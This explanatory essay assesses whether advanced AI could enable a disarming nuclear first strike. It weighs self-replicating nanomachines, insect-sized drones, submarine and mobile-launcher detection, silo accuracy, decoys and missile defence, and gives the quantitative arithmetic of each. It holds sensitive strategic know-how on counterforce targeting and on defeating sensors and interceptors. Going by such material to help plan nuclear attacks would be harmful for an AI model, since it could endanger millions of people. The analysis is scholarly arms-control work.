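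The main dispute was whether mechanical positioning could replace the carefully shaped surroundings that an enzyme provides, and an exchange of letters couldn't settle it. The New Atlantis (2004) concluded that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. That was a fair response to the claim that his idea was impossible, but his supporters had no working device to show that it was possible.

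In 2006 a US National Research Council panel considered the question in a review of federal nanotechnology research. It accepted that theorists could make calculations about such systems, but found that their eventual speed, error rates and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time" (quoted in Wikipedia's article *K. Eric Drexler*). The panel recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations.

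Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of Drexler's followers, led a small group, mostly theorists, that tried to build with diamond. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), an essay by a computational physicist, reviews the group's work. In one simulation, a germanium-tipped tool was meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. It failed four times out of five because the pair needed less energy to come away with the tool than to stay behind. The group later reported that a better simulation succeeded every time, which the physicist finds hard to believe.

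The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one laboratory had ever imaged the atoms on the relevant surface, so the team would not have known whether it had succeeded. It turned to silicon and made an atomic-scale switch that a probe could flip mechanically. This was mechanosynthesis of a sort, although the probe did not add any atoms.

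### Growing from a gram to a tonne

If someone solved all these problems and had one gram of working replicators, 20 doublings would turn it into 2²⁰ grams, or about 1.05 tonnes. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) cites Drexler's calculation that a molecular manufacturing system could produce its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. At that rate, the 20 doublings would take about five and a half hours.

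**Energy.** Freitas assumes that the chemistry takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram, so making the whole tonne takes 100 gigajoules, or 28 megawatt-hours, which is little for a factory. But replicators make half the final mass in the last doubling, so they need 50 gigajoules in under 17 minutes. That takes 50 megawatts, up from 100 watts for the original gram. Freitas and Merkle (2004) calculate in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that their own crude first-generation design would use roughly 40 to 150 times as much energy per kilogram, which would raise the final demand to several gigawatts.

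Sunlight is a weak substitute for a power station. Freitas puts visible sunlight at noon at no more than 400 watts per square metre. Even with perfect conversion, a square metre of collectors could power the production of only 14 grams of new machinery an hour, and the last doubling would require 12.5 hectares of them.

Living matter contains plenty of carbon for self-replicating nanobots, but much less sulphur than they might need. Freitas found that the proposed diamond-like designs contained 19 to 41 times as much sulphur, by weight, as living tissue, so a tonne of machines would need the sulphur from 19 to 41 tonnes of biomass unless designers found a way to use less. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine replicators that live on sunlight and air. A cubic metre of air holds only about 0.2 grams of carbon, so machines containing half a tonne of carbon would need all the carbon in about 2.5 million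 cubic metres of air.

Most of the energy replicators use ends up as waste heat. The last doubling could release enough to boil away 19 tonnes of water in 17 minutes. Replicators that could not get rid of this heat would overheat or have to slow down.

A small power station could still supply enough power for growth to a tonne. Another 20 doublings would, in theory, take only five and a half more hours and bring the total to about a million tonnes, but the last doubling would require about 50 terawatts. All of humanity used about 12 terawatts in 1998, according to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, an earlier book by Freitas. Growth would have slowed long before that point, and Freitas and Merkle add that replicators would also wear out, suffer damage or be needed for other work.

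Freitas applied similar reasoning to grey goo. With a copying time of 100 seconds and no other limit, a single replicator could convert the biosphere in about two hours. If its descendants spread from one place at wind speed, they would need about a month. If they also worked slowly enough to limit the extra warming to about 4°C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection, they would need about 20 months.

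An attacker could overcome the limit set by wind by releasing replicators in many places. Heat is a harder limit to avoid, though McCluskey, a critic of the paper, suggests that replicators could first cut living things into pieces and delay the chemistry that releases most of the heat. Freitas also estimated that machines living on sunlight and air could black out the sky in less than three days. Yudkowsky and Soares think he allowed for more radiation shielding than the machines would need, and that the true figure could be anywhere from three hours to thirty days.

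These disputes matter more for human extinction than for deterrence, because a state has no use for a weapon that consumes the biosphere it lives in. A tonne of material would be enough for ten million devices weighing a tenth of a gram each, and neither energy nor heat rules that out. But energy and heat limits make it hard for growth to be fast, very large and secret at the same time. They also suggest that an attacker would prefer replicators that stay inside a factory, with a power line and a cooling system. Drexler came to favour this arrangement for safety reasons, and in 2004 he proposed "autoproductive" systems. Freitas and Merkle explain that these cannot copy themselves without outside help.

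### Where the science stands

No laboratory has publicly demonstrated a programmable machine that builds copies of itself out of stiff materials. The 2023 reviewer considered diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead", although a reader replied that two or three private companies were still pursuing it. Drexler has since launched MSEP.one, free software for designing nanoscale machines, which he hopes will help volunteers build a library of parts for a nanofactory (*Molecular Assemblers (Advanced Nanotech)*). Contrary Research, which writes for investors, thinks general manufacturing at the atomic scale is at least decades away.

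Researchers have made more progress with softer molecular machines. Three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize for making molecular lifts, muscles and axles. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule and sets it down elsewhere, driven by changes in the surrounding solution. Other researchers fold DNA into cages and flasks, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice.

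AI's clearest contribution has been in protein design. In 2025 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported computer-designed enzymes that carry out a reaction in several steps, something the field had long struggled to do. The same year, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. These viruses replicate, but only by using the machinery of a living cell.

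Yudkowsky and Soares treat biology as proof that much more is possible. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, and many strains copy themselves in 10 to 20 hours. Ribosomes build a huge variety of structures from coded instructions. Evolution can reach a design only if every step towards it is useful, and it builds mostly with proteins, whose shape depends on weak forces. An intelligent designer could use proteins to make stronger tools, then use those to make even stronger ones. They say Drexler's deliberately conservative calculations in *Nanosystems* allow for factories that double every hour.

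This is good evidence that self-replicating machines can exist, and that evolution has not found the best ones. It is weaker evidence for the last stage, because the biological examples all involve soft molecules in water. Progress on proteins may not carry over either. AI learned to predict protein shapes from a public archive of well over 100,000 experimentally determined structures, and no comparable archive exists for mechanosynthesis.

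Much then depends on how far a superintelligence could get by thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is mostly cognitive and would need only a fairly short period of testing. The physicist who reviewed the diamond project expects laboratory work to limit the pace. Exact quantum calculations are too hard for all but very small systems, good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and experimenters still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong. The physicist guessed that, at the 2023 rate of research, the technology was at least 60 years away, if it happens at all. That estimate explicitly excludes an intelligence explosion, so it doesn't refute people who expect one, but it does show how much an explosion would have to speed up research.

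### Drones the size of insects and mice

Very small drones need no new physics or chemistry, and engineers can estimate what they could do. A hovering drone's endurance is approximately

t = f × e / p

where f is the battery's share of the total mass, e is the energy it stores per kilogram and p is the power needed to hover per kilogram of drone.

The Crazyflie, a research quadcopter made by the Swedish company Bitcraze, weighs 27 grams, about as much as a mouse. Its 7-gram battery stores about 130 watt-hours per kilogram, and the drone draws roughly 8 watts in flight. The formula gives a flight time of about seven minutes, which matches Bitcraze's advertised figure. Military models fly longer. The Black Hornet 3, a 33-gram helicopter that several armies use for scouting, flies for up to 25 minutes and has a radio range of about two kilometres, according to its manufacturer.

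Insect-sized aircraft are much less mature. Noah Jafferis and colleagues at Harvard reported in *Nature* in 2019 that their flapping robot, which weighed 259 milligrams with its electronics, used 110 to 120 milliwatts. It ran on solar cells under bright lamps instead of a battery, and its flights were extremely short. If a third of its mass were a battery that stored around 250 watt-hours per kilogram, as electric car batteries do, it could fly for about 11 minutes, but batteries that small usually store much less energy per kilogram.

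Better technology would extend a mouse-sized drone's range, but probably not enough to reach many of Russia's and China's silos, which are hundreds of kilometres from any border or coast. If a battery storing 400 watt-hours per kilogram made up half the drone's mass, and its hover power were cut to 160 watts per kilogram of total mass, it could stay up for 75 minutes. At ten metres per second, it would cover 45 kilometres in still air.

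Tiny drones could in principle fly much farther than batteries allow. Ruby-throated hummingbirds weigh a few grams and can fly about 800 kilometres nonstop across the Gulf of Mexico, because fat stores many times as much energy as a battery of the same weight. Superhuman engineers might learn to build a comparable engine. Drones can also land and wait, which extends their endurance to days but not their range, so for now something larger has to carry them close to the target.

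Larger swarms would be harder to transport. A billion drones of 20 grams each, the upper end of Aschenbrenner's "millions or billions", would weigh 20,000 tonnes, or about 800 full lorry-loads. A million would fit on one lorry, but each would still have to navigate to its target. Small antennas and batteries limit radio range, and transmissions can reveal the drones. Progress in AI would probably help most by reducing the need for a radio link, though running AI onboard would use some power. It would help less with the weather, since a strong wind can blow faster than an insect-sized aircraft can fly.

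Payload is the tightest limit. A mouse-sized drone can carry several grams, enough to injure a person or damage an antenna, a camera or an exposed cable, while an insect-sized one can carry a fraction of a gram. Swarms could threaten guards, crews and communications long before they could threaten a missile in a silo with a concrete lid.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

The nearest real case is Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. Ukraine's security service had spent about 18 months smuggling the drones into Russia, hidden in the roofs of wooden cabins on lorries. The lorries parked near the bases, the roofs opened and the drones flew out, and operators guided them over Russian mobile-phone networks. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

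These were ordinary quadcopters, far larger than a mouse. Ukraine said it had used 117 of them and hit 41 aircraft. American officials said about 20 were hit and about 10 destroyed. Satellite images confirmed losses at two of the five bases Ukraine named as targets. Russia can't easily replace the bombers, because it no longer makes the older types.

The attack supports part of the scenarios. Cheap drones crossed a nuclear power's territory undetected and destroyed some of the aircraft that carry its nuclear weapons. AI contributed little, if anything. Destroying aircraft at two of five bases was a remarkable success for Ukraine, but the same result in a splendid first strike would have been a catastrophe for the attacker. Even destroying every Russian bomber would have spared the warheads on land-based missiles and submarines, which make up nearly 90 percent of those deployed. The surprise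 is also difficult to repeat, because Russian guards now have a reason to search lorries for drones.

The bombers were also unusually easy targets. They stood in the open at bases that anybody can find on commercial satellite images, and they had thin skins and fuel in their wings, so a small charge in the right place could destroy one. A silo is just as easy to find, but its steel and concrete lid is built to survive a nuclear explosion some distance away, and a quadcopter's payload would hardly mark it. Submarines in port and mobile launchers parked in the open are more like the bombers, but flying drones can't reach a submarine on patrol.

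## Finding and destroying a rival's nuclear forces

Attackers already know where a rival's silos are, so the debate about AI and silos is mostly about destroying them, while the debate about submarines and mobile launchers is mostly about finding them.

### Why seawater hides submarines

Radar works well in air, which barely absorbs radio waves. Seawater conducts electricity because of its salt, and a radio wave passing through a conductor loses its energy by driving currents in it. The depth at which the wave has fallen to about 37 percent of its original strength is roughly

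δ = 500 / √(σf) metres

where σ is the conductivity of the water (about 4 siemens per metre) and f is the frequency in hertz. At one gigahertz, a common radar frequency, that depth is less than a centimetre. Even at 20 kilohertz, far below any radar, it is less than two metres.

Blue-green light travels farther. If it lost 3 percent of its strength per metre in very clear water, a laser pulse that travelled to a submarine 100 metres down and back would keep about 0.2 percent of its strength. At 200 metres, it would keep about 0.0005 percent. Both figures are before any other losses.

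Low-frequency sound, however, can cross hundreds of miles of deep ocean, because differences in temperature and pressure bend it back towards a middle layer called the deep sound channel.

### What the sensors can detect

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale reviews the main ways of finding a submarine. The ranges here are his.

| Sensor | What it detects | Reach | Main limits |
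|---|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | The submarine's own noise | Varies with the submarine and the water | Quiet submarines, noisy seas |
| Low-frequency active sonar | Echoes from the hull | About 50 to 100 km | Reveals the searcher |
| Magnetic sensor | The steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field | A few hundred metres, or 6 km for a Chinese superconducting device | Signal fades with the cube of distance |
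| Satellite radar | Traces of the wake on the surface | Global | Deep, slow submarines leave little trace |
| Lidar (laser ranging) | Light reflected from the hull | Depths of up to 200 m, with 500 m in development in China | Cloud, sea ice |
| Neutrino detector | Particles from the reactor | Not demonstrated | Detectors are huge or speculative |

Passive sonar, which only listens, is still the main way to find submarines, but they have become much quieter. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, making a submarine 20 decibels quieter cuts a given sonar's detection range by a factor of 10 and the area it can cover by a factor of 100. Tom Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, writes that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking for all submarines, despite better sonar and signal processing. Shipping is making the oceans noisier, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024)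 found that warming water is reducing acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas it studied.

Navies have therefore come to rely more on active sonar, which sends out pulses and listens for echoes. It can find even a completely silent submarine, but the submarine usually detects the search first and can move away. This is because the pulse only has to travel one way to reach the submarine, while the searcher has to hear a faint echo after a two-way trip.

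A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive has only ten times the range. Magnetic sensors can confirm a suspected position but are poorly suited to searching an ocean. Satellite radar covers huge areas but detects only effects at the surface. A missile submarine is about 170 metres long and inevitably disturbs the water, and Stefanick accepts that radar can sometimes detect the effects. However, he found no public evidence that it can do this reliably in the open ocean against submarines moving deep and slowly.

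Detecting submarines by the neutrinos from their reactors is the most exotic possibility. Nothing can shield these neutrinos, but they pass through detectors almost as easily as through the sea. Chyba (2020) reviewed many new technologies in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, and neutrino detection was the only one he thought unlikely to see significant use within 20 years. Pimpale is more hopeful, citing some speculative quantum effects and a recent detector with a target of only three kilograms.

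Eli Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, is more sceptical than either of them. He concludes that quantum sensors and advanced microphones don't address what currently limits detection, and that lidar and space-based sensors would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future. He found only one approach promising, using AI to process passive sonar, and judged the gains "evolutionary, rather than revolutionary".

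### What AI adds

AI can extract more information from the weak signals a submarine gives off, especially by combining them, though it can't make the signals stronger. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a patch of sea contains a submarine. Three different sensors each give a reading that is ten times as likely if a submarine is there as if it isn't. Together, the readings multiply the odds by 1,000, which raises the chance to about 50%. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that in the most plausible version of the scenario, AI would combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data with intercepted signals and reports from spies on a huge scale.

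The multiplication is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent. A decoy built to fool all three would produce the same confidence as a real submarine.

False alarms are another obstacle. Stefanick explains that a wide search involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a submarine is present, nearly all of them about empty water. At a million decisions an hour, an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce 240 false submarines a day. Operators can make the algorithm less sensitive, but then it misses more real submarines. Larger arrays and longer listening times reduce both kinds of error, until the ocean's fluctuations distort the sound too much for further improvement.

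If AI processing recovered six decibels of signal, passive sonar would detect a given submarine from twice as far away. Any navy would value that, but making the submarine 20 decibels quieter would more than cancel the gain.

Other experts expect much more. In *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 study from the Australian National University, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues thought the oceans were at least likely to become transparent by the 2050s in most circumstances. David Stupples, an electronic engineer in London, suggests the mid-2030s, according to Asia Times. The same article describes Chinese claims that a sensor network could cut the survivability of enemy submarines to 5 percent. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, replied that this would require several connected layers of sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target vessels sound.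 China has a Transparent Oceans initiative, but Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that public information about it is limited and that his conclusions were tentative.

### Searching an ocean with drones

Underwater drones carry sensors to places where a navy has few ships. How many an attacker would need depends on how searches work. A searcher who covers a field in parallel strips will find a stationary object by the end of the last strip. A submarine can wander into a strip that the searcher has already covered, so the chance of finding it keeps rising but never reaches 100 percent. For a random search, a standard approximation is

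P = 1 − e^(−2rvnt/A)

where r is each drone's detection range, v its speed, n the number of drones, t the time and A the area. As an illustration, take 1,000 drones that move at 10 km/h and detect every submarine within 10 kilometres. In 10 million square kilometres of ocean, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding a given submarine after 50 hours and a 95 percent chance after 150 hours. If eight submarines were at sea, the chance of having found all eight by then would be about 66 percent.

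A country with an automated drone industry could build 1,000 drones, so the number needed doesn't rule the scenario out. The detection range is the weak point. At one kilometre, the drones would take about two months to achieve the same result. They would also have to follow each submarine after finding it, which Pimpale says is difficult because diesel engines are noisy, small drones have less sensitive sensors, and a submarine can lead a drone past microphones or warships on the submarine's side. He thinks AI could make the drones autonomous enough and small nuclear reactors could power them.

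Destroying a submarine after finding it is comparatively easy. By Pimpale's figures, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a modern missile submarine within 2.25 miles (3.6 kilometres). A submarine moving at 10 km/h would take about 22 minutes to travel that far, so the attacker would need a recent fix on its position, a fast weapon or several warheads.

### Pimpale's case and Stefanick's

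Pimpale argues that many imperfect sensors together might make the oceans transparent, though he agrees that no single sensor will. He says most of the remaining work is in software, where AI speeds up research the most. He estimates that a country with a large AI lead could build a useful surveillance system in two to four years, while designing and building a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven, even with AI doing nearly all the design. He also suggests that the attacker could hide its preparations by adding radar functions to a communications network such as Starlink.

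Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable second-strike forces "over the next 20 years and beyond". Much of his argument concerns geography. American submarines can spread out across the open ocean, while Russia and China keep theirs in "bastions", waters close to home that their aircraft, surface ships and attack submarines can defend. New sensors, drones and mines are much easier to install and maintain near home than off an enemy's coast, so they will probably protect the bastions before they threaten them. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to send into the bastions than it once did. It had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, and 50 in the whole navy in 2022.

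Stefanick and Sanchez have the stronger argument on the physics, since better software would not remove the main limits on Pimpale's sensors. Pimpale's strongest point is against Stefanick's assumption that the major powers will improve their technology roughly in parallel. Pimpale concedes that the sceptics "may well be right" if they do, but his scenario gives one side a lead of many years in AI-accelerated sensor research. Even so, his comparison of two to four years with five to seven is too favourable to the attacker, because the defender needn't wait for new submarines. It could order existing ones to go slower and deeper, or deploy decoys that play recordings of them.

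### The Cold War precedent

American forces have tracked a rival's missile submarines before. Early Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to come close to the American coast, and many passed through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain on the way. The US Navy placed microphones on the seabed to pick up sound travelling through the deep sound channel. This gave a submarine's approximate position, and the Navy then sent aircraft and attack submarines to find its exact one.

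Longer-range missiles later let Soviet submarines stay in bastions. The United States responded by towing microphones behind ships and gathering intelligence, including by tapping Soviet undersea cables. Pimpale quotes a commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, who recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, argues that the Soviet Union adapted slowly at times between the 1960s and 1980s. It was late both to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them. This is the best evidence that a superpower can spend years in a window of vulnerability. It also shows how much a secret advantage can matter, since the tracking of Soviet submarines was better than most outsiders knew.

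Winter-Levy, who described the work to 80,000 Hours, says the advantage never amounted to a splendid first strike. The Soviet Union still had silos and, later, mobile launchers, and its submarines eventually became quieter. Owen Cote (2019), an expert on submarine warfare, says that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. Much of the American success came from the fact that Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow exits to reach the open ocean. A retired US naval intelligence officer said in 2018 that even Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the navy to be sure of finding them when a crisis began.

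### How far a mobile launcher can go

Radar satellites can already image moving trucks. The difficulty is keeping track of a mobile launcher between the last sighting and the arrival of a weapon. If it can drive in any direction at speed v, then after time t it may be anywhere in an area of

A = π(vt)²

A launcher moving at an illustrative 50 km/h could be anywhere within 25 kilometres of its starting point after 30 minutes, an area of about 1,960 square kilometres. After three minutes the area is only about 20 square kilometres, because it grows with the square of the elapsed time.

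Most public models assume that the attacker covers the whole area a launcher could have reached since it was last located with nuclear explosions. If one warhead can destroy a launcher anywhere within 30 square kilometres, the attacker needs one warhead per launcher after three minutes and at least 66 after 30 minutes. Destroying China's 132 truck-mounted intercontinental launchers after 30 minutes would therefore take more than 8,700 warheads, over twice the American stockpile.

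A launcher can keep moving while the attacker's missile is in flight. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might take ten minutes, by which time the launcher could be anywhere in about 220 square kilometres. At eight warheads per launcher, the attacker would need 1,056 for all 132 launchers, or about 60 percent of those the United States has deployed. To use fewer, it would have to correct the missile's aim in flight. In practice, launchers usually need suitable roads, which reduces the number of places to hit.

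Satellites have become cheap enough to shorten the gaps between sightings. Fetter and Sankaran's *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024) compares a French imaging satellite of the late 1980s, which cost $200 million and had a resolution of 10 metres, with today's SkySats, which cost less than $5 million and have a resolution of half a metre. Twenty-one SkySats can photograph a given place six times a day on average, and their operator, Planet, plans to increase this to up to 30 times a day. At that rate, a mobile launcher could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometres by the time of the next picture, 48 minutes later. Unlike photography, radar works at night and through cloud, and Pimpale says radar satellites already pass over a given region about every half hour. The United States plans to begin launching in 2028 a satellite network that would track moving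 vehicles continuously.

AI would help analysts keep up with all these images. Militaries can train it on pictures of launchers from parades in Beijing, along with what they know of the trucks' weight and speed. Thomas MacDonald's *Tracking mobile missiles* (2025) examines how far such tracking could go and how a defender might respond. If satellite coverage is intermittent, crews can stay in a shelter while a satellite passes and drive when none is overhead. Many Russian and Chinese patrol routes run through mountains, which cast shadows that radar can't reach. Driving faster also helps, because the area an attacker has to search grows with the square of the launcher's speed. Travelling at 70 km/h instead of 50 nearly doubles that area.

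Continuous coverage from many angles would defeat most of these tactics. Pimpale therefore thinks mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines and that the sensing needs no AI advantage. The surprise attack he describes, on launchers in their garrisons, would require almost no tracking, but a government that feared for its submarines could keep its launchers permanently on the move.

### Accuracy and missile silos

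Silos don't move, so accuracy matters most. Engineers measure it by circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle in which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance R, its chance of success is approximately

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

With R at 100 metres, a CEP of 100 metres gives a 50 percent chance of destroying the target, and a CEP of 50 metres gives 94 percent. Greater accuracy also allows much smaller warheads, because the distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with only the cube root of its yield. Halving the CEP lets the attacker use a warhead with an eighth of the yield and keep the same chance of destroying the target.

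The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have made the best-known argument that such improvements are undermining deterrence. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and concluded that it could plausibly destroy Russia's entire long-range nuclear arsenal. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argued that greater accuracy was making hardened weapons vulnerable and that better sensors were making hidden weapons vulnerable too.

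Their later work also considers low-yield warheads. According to figures Pimpale takes from it, a 5-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 50 metres could destroy a hardened silo, and 0.3 kilotons would be enough with a CEP of 10 to 15 metres. Several countries have short- and medium-range missiles with 50-metre accuracy, but no country has an intercontinental missile that accurate.

Smaller warheads could make an attack more thinkable by killing fewer people. Pimpale cites a 1986 study that estimated a Soviet-style attack on American silos with half-megaton ground bursts would cause 2.2 to 14.9 million deaths from fallout. He thinks 0.3-kiloton warheads might reduce the toll to tens of thousands, most of them military personnel. The reduction would be smaller at bomber bases, because many are near cities. The same study estimated that attacks on those bases would immediately kill 4.2 to 6.7 million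 people.

Critics have mostly questioned whether a government could rely on such calculations. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, and Chen Yali argued in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (2006) that American leaders could not be confident enough in a first strike. Pimpale, who is sympathetic to Lieber and Press, says that the 2006 model makes several optimistic assumptions and that their later paper doesn't analyse submarine-hunting technology in depth. Stefanick's detailed study of that technology reached the opposite conclusion.

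Missile failures also limit how many silos an attacker can destroy, however accurate its missiles are. Suppose one missile in ten fails and every other missile destroys its silo. Firing two at each silo would leave 1 percent of silos intact, or three or four of China's 343. An attacker that noticed the failures could fire replacements, though the defender might launch its surviving missiles first.

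### Decoys, netting and jamming

Lieber and Press's argument is stronger for silos than for hidden forces, because silos can't move, while mobile launchers and submarines can conceal their location, sometimes cheaply. MacDonald notes that a defender can cover roads with netting. Metal mesh with fine enough holes blocks radar, just as the mesh in a microwave oven door blocks microwaves, and opaque fabric on top blocks cameras.

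Pimpale thinks a defender could put up such tunnels within months. He suggests the attacker could then look for exhaust gases seeping through the mesh, using satellites that shine lasers of two colours and compare how much of each the gas absorbs. The defender could respond by sealing and ventilating the tunnels, or by powering the launchers electrically. By then it would have spent heavily and turned a cheap mobile force into something like the system the United States planned in the late 1970s, which would have shuffled 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters. The United States abandoned that plan as too expensive and unpopular. But the defender's missiles might still survive.

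Jamming hides a radar signal in noise or sends back false reflections. A jammer also reveals its own position, so the defender would need to put some jammers where there are no launchers.

Decoys make launchers harder to target even when AI is good at recognising them. Suppose China gave each of its 132 launchers nine decoys, making 1,320 possible targets. An AI system that identified 99 percent of real launchers and rejected 90 percent of decoys would cut the target list to about 250. That would save the attacker more than a thousand warheads, but the list would omit about one real launcher on average, and the attacker would not know which.

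Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help those who deceive as much as those who search, and that some of the search problems may stay intractable however good AI becomes. Fetter and Sankaran likewise expect new technologies both to expose nuclear forces and to give them better ways to mislead an adversary.

A defender hiding its launchers has better training data than an attacker looking for them. It knows what the launchers look and sound like, and can test decoys against its own detection software until the software classifies them as real. The attacker has to learn from whatever the defender lets it see, and in peacetime it may see very little of how the defender's nuclear forces would behave in a war. The defender could also stage misleading exercises to teach the attacker's AI the wrong patterns.

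A search can be intractable in two senses. In the computational sense, the number of possibilities grows so fast that no known method can find the best answer in a reasonable time. K. E. Trummel and J. R. Weisinger proved in 1986 that planning an ideal route for even one searcher belongs to a class of problems believed to have this property. This alone gives the defender little protection, because a good route is often nearly as useful as the ideal one. The second sense is stronger and concerns missing information. If a submarine's sound has faded far enough into the background, or a decoy and a launcher give identical readings, no amount of intelligence can identify the target from the sensor data.

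An attacker can respond to decoys by building different kinds of sensors, which makes the defender's task harder. A convincing decoy has to match the real launcher in heat, weight, radio traffic and the behaviour of its guards, and it has to fool sensors that the defender may not know exist. A single spy could also reveal which trucks are empty.

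## Intercepting every missile

The counterforce strike in Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* relies on missile defence to stop whatever is fired by a submarine or a few mobile launchers that survive the first strike. The better the defence works, the more launchers the first strike can miss without failing.

In the boost phase, a long-range missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. In the midcourse phase, its warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the terminal phase, they fall through the atmosphere to their targets in less than a minute. Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only system that defends the whole continental United States, tries to hit warheads in space. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, each a rocket carrying a 1.4-metre "kill vehicle" that destroys its target by crashing into it.

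### The steps of an interception

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within about a minute of launch. Thick cloud can hide a missile until it is about 7 kilometres up, which takes roughly 30 seconds for a solid-fuel missile and 45 for a liquid-fuel one. AI could determine more quickly whether a heat source is a missile and where it is heading, but it can't shorten the delay caused by cloud.

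Once a missile's engines stop, gravity determines its path, so ordinary computers can predict it well from a few good radar measurements. AI would help most in a large attack, by keeping the tracks of hundreds of objects separate and deciding which ones each radar should watch. The main limits on tracking are the small number of radars and an enemy's ability to disrupt them. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of ionised gas more than 400 kilometres wide. The system's main tracking radars could not follow objects inside or behind it.

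**Telling warheads from decoys.** Along with its warhead, a missile releases its spent final stage, scraps of insulation and perhaps decoys. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon of metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a warhead weighing hundreds of kilograms. An attacker can also hide the warhead inside a balloon and release empty balloons around it.

AI could probably find small differences in brightness, temperature and spin that current software misses. But like AI that searches for mobile launchers, it would have few examples to learn from and could not distinguish objects that look identical to every sensor. The American Physical Society points out that an enemy could conceal a warhead in a balloon and test the balloon indoors, where the defender could not observe it.

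A defender could get around this by testing how heavy each object is. Pimpale suggests firing laser pulses that vaporise a little of each object's surface. The vapour gives the object a small push, and the same push changes the speed of a 2-kilogram balloon 150 times as much as that of a 300-kilogram warhead. The attacker could respond with heavier decoys, but these would leave less room for warheads. The defender could also wait for the atmosphere to strip the light decoys away. That happens only about ten seconds before the warhead explodes, so every city would need its own interceptors nearby.

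**Guidance.** The kill vehicle's infrared sensor first sees the objects as points of light, about a minute before impact, and can make out their shapes only in the last few seconds. Optics explains why. A sensor with an opening of width D, observing at wavelength λ, can distinguish details of size L from a distance of roughly

L × D / λ

A kill vehicle with a 15-centimetre aperture, observing at a wavelength of 10 micrometres, could make out a 1.5-metre warhead from about 22 kilometres away. If the two were closing at 10 kilometres per second, the kill vehicle would have about two seconds before reaching it.

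It also needs time and fuel to change course. If it identified the real warhead ten seconds before impact, and the warhead was a kilometre to one side, it would have to accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, twice the acceleration of gravity, for the whole ten seconds. Pimpale expects AI-assisted research to improve this greatly, because the present kill vehicles date from the 1990s and depend heavily on software. Better software would help the vehicle use the available time well, but the size of its sensor and fuel tank would still limit it.

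**Impact.** At these speeds a direct hit will usually wreck a warhead, but the defenders need to know whether they hit the right object. The United States has put 22 simple light sensors on commercial satellites to record the flash of a collision. The American Physical Society thinks these sensors might distinguish a destroyed warhead from a destroyed balloon, but is less sure they could distinguish a destroyed warhead from a piece of the rocket. If AI could interpret the flashes reliably, defenders could fire a few interceptors, check the result, and fire again only at the warheads that survived. The present system has never been tested in this way.

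### How many interceptors a perfect defence needs

Suppose each interceptor has a probability p of destroying its target, and the defender fires k of them at each of N warheads. A warhead gets through if all k interceptors fail, which has a probability of (1 − p)^k. The chance that no warhead gets through is therefore

(1 − (1 − p)^k)^N

Pimpale gives each of the 44 American interceptors a 55 percent chance of success. Four shots at a warhead would stop it about 96 percent of the time, close to the 97 percent that President Trump claimed in 2017. But at four shots each, the 44 interceptors can cover only 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is about 63 percent. For a 90 percent chance of stopping 300 warheads, the defender would need about ten shots at each, or 3,000 interceptors. Even the 64 warheads on one Russian submarine would require more than 500.

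The 55 percent comes from intercept tests, in which the system has hit its target 11 times out of 20 since 1999. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 77 percent. Over that range, the chance of stopping all 11 warheads runs from about 7 to 97 percent. The latest four tests, between 2014 and 2023, all succeeded, so the system may have improved. But the Pentagon scheduled every successful test for favourable conditions, when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. Only two of the 20 tests used a target with an intercontinental missile's range.

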